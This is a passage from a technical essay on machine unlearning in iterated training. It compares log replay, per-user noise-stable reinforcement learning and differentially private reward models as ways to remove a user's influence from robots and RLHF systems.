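When a user nudges the robot, the log records part of the robot's own behaviour as if the user had chosen it. Suppose the removed user taught the robot to put objects down at height 1, and the next user wants height 0. With α at 0.3, the log records 0.7. If the robot had aimed for 0.2 without the removed user's influence, the log would have recorded 0.14. Replay trains on the 0.7, so it preserves some of what the removed user taught.

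On the delivery robot, replay ended further from the counterfactual than noise explains for every tested α from 0.2 to 0.6. Pathak and Krishna then rebuilt the corrections using each user's true preferred action, which a real operator wouldn't know. For α up to 0.3, this removed 43 to 64% of the excess habit but hardly changed the distance between the policies' actions. The remaining error arose because the removed user had changed which situations the other users saw, and the log had no corrections for the situations they would otherwise have seen. The version of this repair that an operator could compute did worse than plain replay.

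In another experiment, the operator stopped taking corrections from a harmful user and kept training with the rest. This user had taught the delivery robot to prefer one gap, and all the remaining users preferred the other. At first, the robot used the harmful user's gap 66 percentage points more often than the counterfactual robot did. The excess fell to 18 points after two rounds but was still 10 after eight, about 15% of its initial size. When the researchers also deleted the harmful user's corrections from the replay buffer, the excess fell to 2 points after two rounds and 1 after eight. In RLHF, the developer should likewise delete S from every dataset that later rounds use, including any fine-tuning examples copied from S.

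These effects are small, and they were measured in small networks with scripted, perfectly consistent users. Even before the researchers removed anyone's influence, the deployed robots were only 1.0 to 1.75 noise floors from the counterfactual. Replaying the log without each of six users ranked their influence no better than counting their corrections did, although it did identify a single clearly harmful user in 85 to 95% of runs.

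### How far comparisons resemble partial corrections

Replaying a preference log from iterated RLHF need not fail the way replaying nudges does, even though the policy writes both responses in a comparison, much as the robot supplies most of a nudged action. The reward model learns from the difference between the responses. If both flatter the user equally, the flattery largely cancels out, and the label affects the score of whatever distinguishes them. Because the label only indicates which response is better, an honest one is closer in this respect to a takeover than to a nudge, which gives the policy a target that contains the old habit.

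The old policy still determines which comparisons exist, and accurate labels can't fill in the missing ones, just as the users' true preferences couldn't fully repair the robot's log. The old policy can also link two qualities. If its more accurate answers tended to be more flattering, labellers who cared only about accuracy would still train the reward model to favour flattery. Varied comparisons would correct this, but a policy with strong tendencies produces few of them.

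Fine-tuning on the preferred responses resembles the robot experiment much more closely. A person chose each response, but the old policy generated it, and the new policy learns to imitate it. A developer who can replace only some of the data should therefore regenerate these examples before replacing the comparisons. Nobody appears to have run the robot experiment with a reward model, so this argument is untested.

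### Training so that most deletions change nothing

Replay takes a lot of computation because deleting data usually changes all the training that came after it. One way to avoid this is to limit each user's influence before anyone asks for a deletion. Pathak and Krishna tried giving each user a separate adapter, a small add-on network that an operator can delete. Deleting one cut the arm's success rate to 2%, because training had made the adapters depend on one another.

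Nguyen-Tang and Arora instead add noise during learning. Their reinforcement learning system meets users one at a time and updates its policy after each. They define removal as exact if it replaces the user with a dummy user chosen in advance and gives the same distribution of results as if the dummy had been there from the start. Replacement keeps the sequence the same length, as the zero-weight examples do in Abdullah X's replay.

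The learner must be ρ-TV-stable: changing one user's data can shift the distribution of everything it produces by a total variation distance of at most ρ. To achieve this, it learns only from noisy totals, such as how often users reached a given state. Suppose a count is 100 and, after adding noise with a standard deviation of 5, the learner uses 103.2. Deleting a user lowers the true count to 99. The value 103.2 is 86% as likely under the new count as under the old one, so the algorithm keeps it with a probability of 86%. Otherwise it reflects the value about the midpoint of the two counts, giving 99 + 100 − 103.2 = 95.8, and retrains from that point. Averaged over all possible noise, the value stays the same 92% of the time, and it always has the correct distribution for the new count.

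If every noisy total stays the same, so does every later policy. Later users would then have interacted with the same policies and responded in the same way, so their recorded data are already correct. The method can therefore reach the rerun counterfactual, usually without collecting new responses. If a test fails, however, the algorithm has to collect responses from later users again, which a company often can't do.

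To limit the number of tests, the algorithm groups users into blocks and adds separate noise to each block's total. One user's data enter only about log₂ T totals, or 20 for a million users. A deletion is expected to take a fraction ρ√(ln T) of the computation needed for retraining, ignoring constant factors. With a million users and ρ at 0.01, that is about 4%.

The noise makes the system learn more slowly. Nguyen-Tang and Arora measure this by regret, the total reward lost compared with always using the best policy. For S states, A actions and H steps per user, their bound is, up to logarithmic factors,

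H²√(SAT) + H³S²A + H^2.5 S²A/ρ.

Only the last term comes from requiring stability, and making retraining ten times rarer raises it tenfold. They also prove that every ρ-TV-stable algorithm must sometimes incur regret of at least the order of H√(SAT) + HSA/ρ, so some extra regret is unavoidable within this approach. If ρ shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, the last term grows no faster than the ordinary regret, and the expected computation per deletion grows only with √T.

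The method works only for problems small enough to list every state. With 100 states, 10 actions and 20 steps, it already stores about two million numbers per user, and its memory use grows with the number of users. In a language model, every possible preceding text is a separate state. The theory applies only when the learner observes rewards directly, so the method has no reward model. For larger problems, the researchers suggest replacing the counts with summaries of features, but they have no results for that case.

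### Differential privacy in the reward model

Differential privacy also limits influence in advance, and it can be applied to large models. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record,

Pr[M(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ E] + δ for every set of outcomes E.

Smaller values of ε and δ give stronger protection. Developers usually provide this protection by limiting the size of each example's gradient and adding random noise to every update.

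Cho and Sun (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, apply this only to the reward model. They protect the whole preference pair, including the prompt and both responses. Under a property called post-processing, a calculation on a private output can't make it less private unless it uses the original data again. The policy therefore meets the same guarantee, without any noise of its own, if it learns about the pairs only through the private reward model's scores.

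It is also better to add the noise to the reward model than to the policy. If the reward model has bounded features and a single trainable layer, the gradient of the Bradley-Terry loss for one pair has a fixed maximum size. A policy's gradient involves dividing by the probability of the response, so it can be arbitrarily large, and limiting its size distorts training more often.

Cho and Sun tested the method on 32,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, training one layer on top of a frozen Gemma-2B model. The private reward model ranked unseen pairs correctly 58.9% of the time at ε = 0.5 and 59.7% at ε = 2. Methods that added noise to policy training reached 52 to 53%, but their rankings came from the policies' own probabilities, so the comparison is indirect. In the language model experiment, the private reward model only selected among responses from the original model, so the test doesn't show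 how well a policy would learn from the reward model's noisy scores. In their theory, the extra loss from privacy falls with the square of the number of comparisons and is proportional to 1/β.

Used as a removal method, differential privacy limits in advance how far the existing models can be from retrained ones. If δ is negligible, the total variation distance for one pair is at most (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1), which is 0.05 at ε = 0.1 and 0.24 at ε = 0.5. The limit weakens quickly for groups, because ε adds up over the pairs. For a user with 50 comparisons, an ε of 0.5 per pair becomes 25, which puts the limit very close to 1, the maximum possible distance. The guarantee would be even less useful against hundreds of coordinated poisoned labels.

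### When the policy stops inheriting the guarantee

The policy does not inherit the reward model's protection if it has any other access to the preference pairs. This happens when developers fine-tune on preferred responses, reuse the prompts for policy training, or choose between policies by testing them on the comparisons. Policy training then needs its own protection. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* provides this for prompts and reports that private reinforcement learning with rewards from an automatic checker still improved a policy.

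The main problem in iterated training is that the developer repeatedly refits the reward model on old pairs. Each refit reveals a little more about a pair it uses, and in the simplest accounting the values of ε add up. If a first-round pair is used in 15 refits at ε = 0.5 each, the total is 7.5 and the limit on the distance rises to 0.999. Tighter accounting lowers this total, but it still grows with every refit.

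If each pair is used in only one fit, its total stays at 0.5. The guarantee then also covers the pair's influence on later comparisons, because that influence reaches later labellers only through policies trained on a private reward model. But each fit then uses only one round's comparisons, and Wolf and colleagues' policies did better when the reward model had learned from every round.

A developer who adds privacy late gets less protection. If only the latest reward model is private, the guarantee applies to the fixed-log counterfactual, where two logs differ in one pair. But without an early pair, the earlier policies might have written different responses, which could have changed thousands of later comparisons, and the guarantee doesn't cover those changes. Cho and Sun's bound on the policy's quality assumes that a fixed reference policy wrote all the compared responses, so it doesn't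 apply once the policy being trained starts writing them, even where the privacy guarantee still holds.
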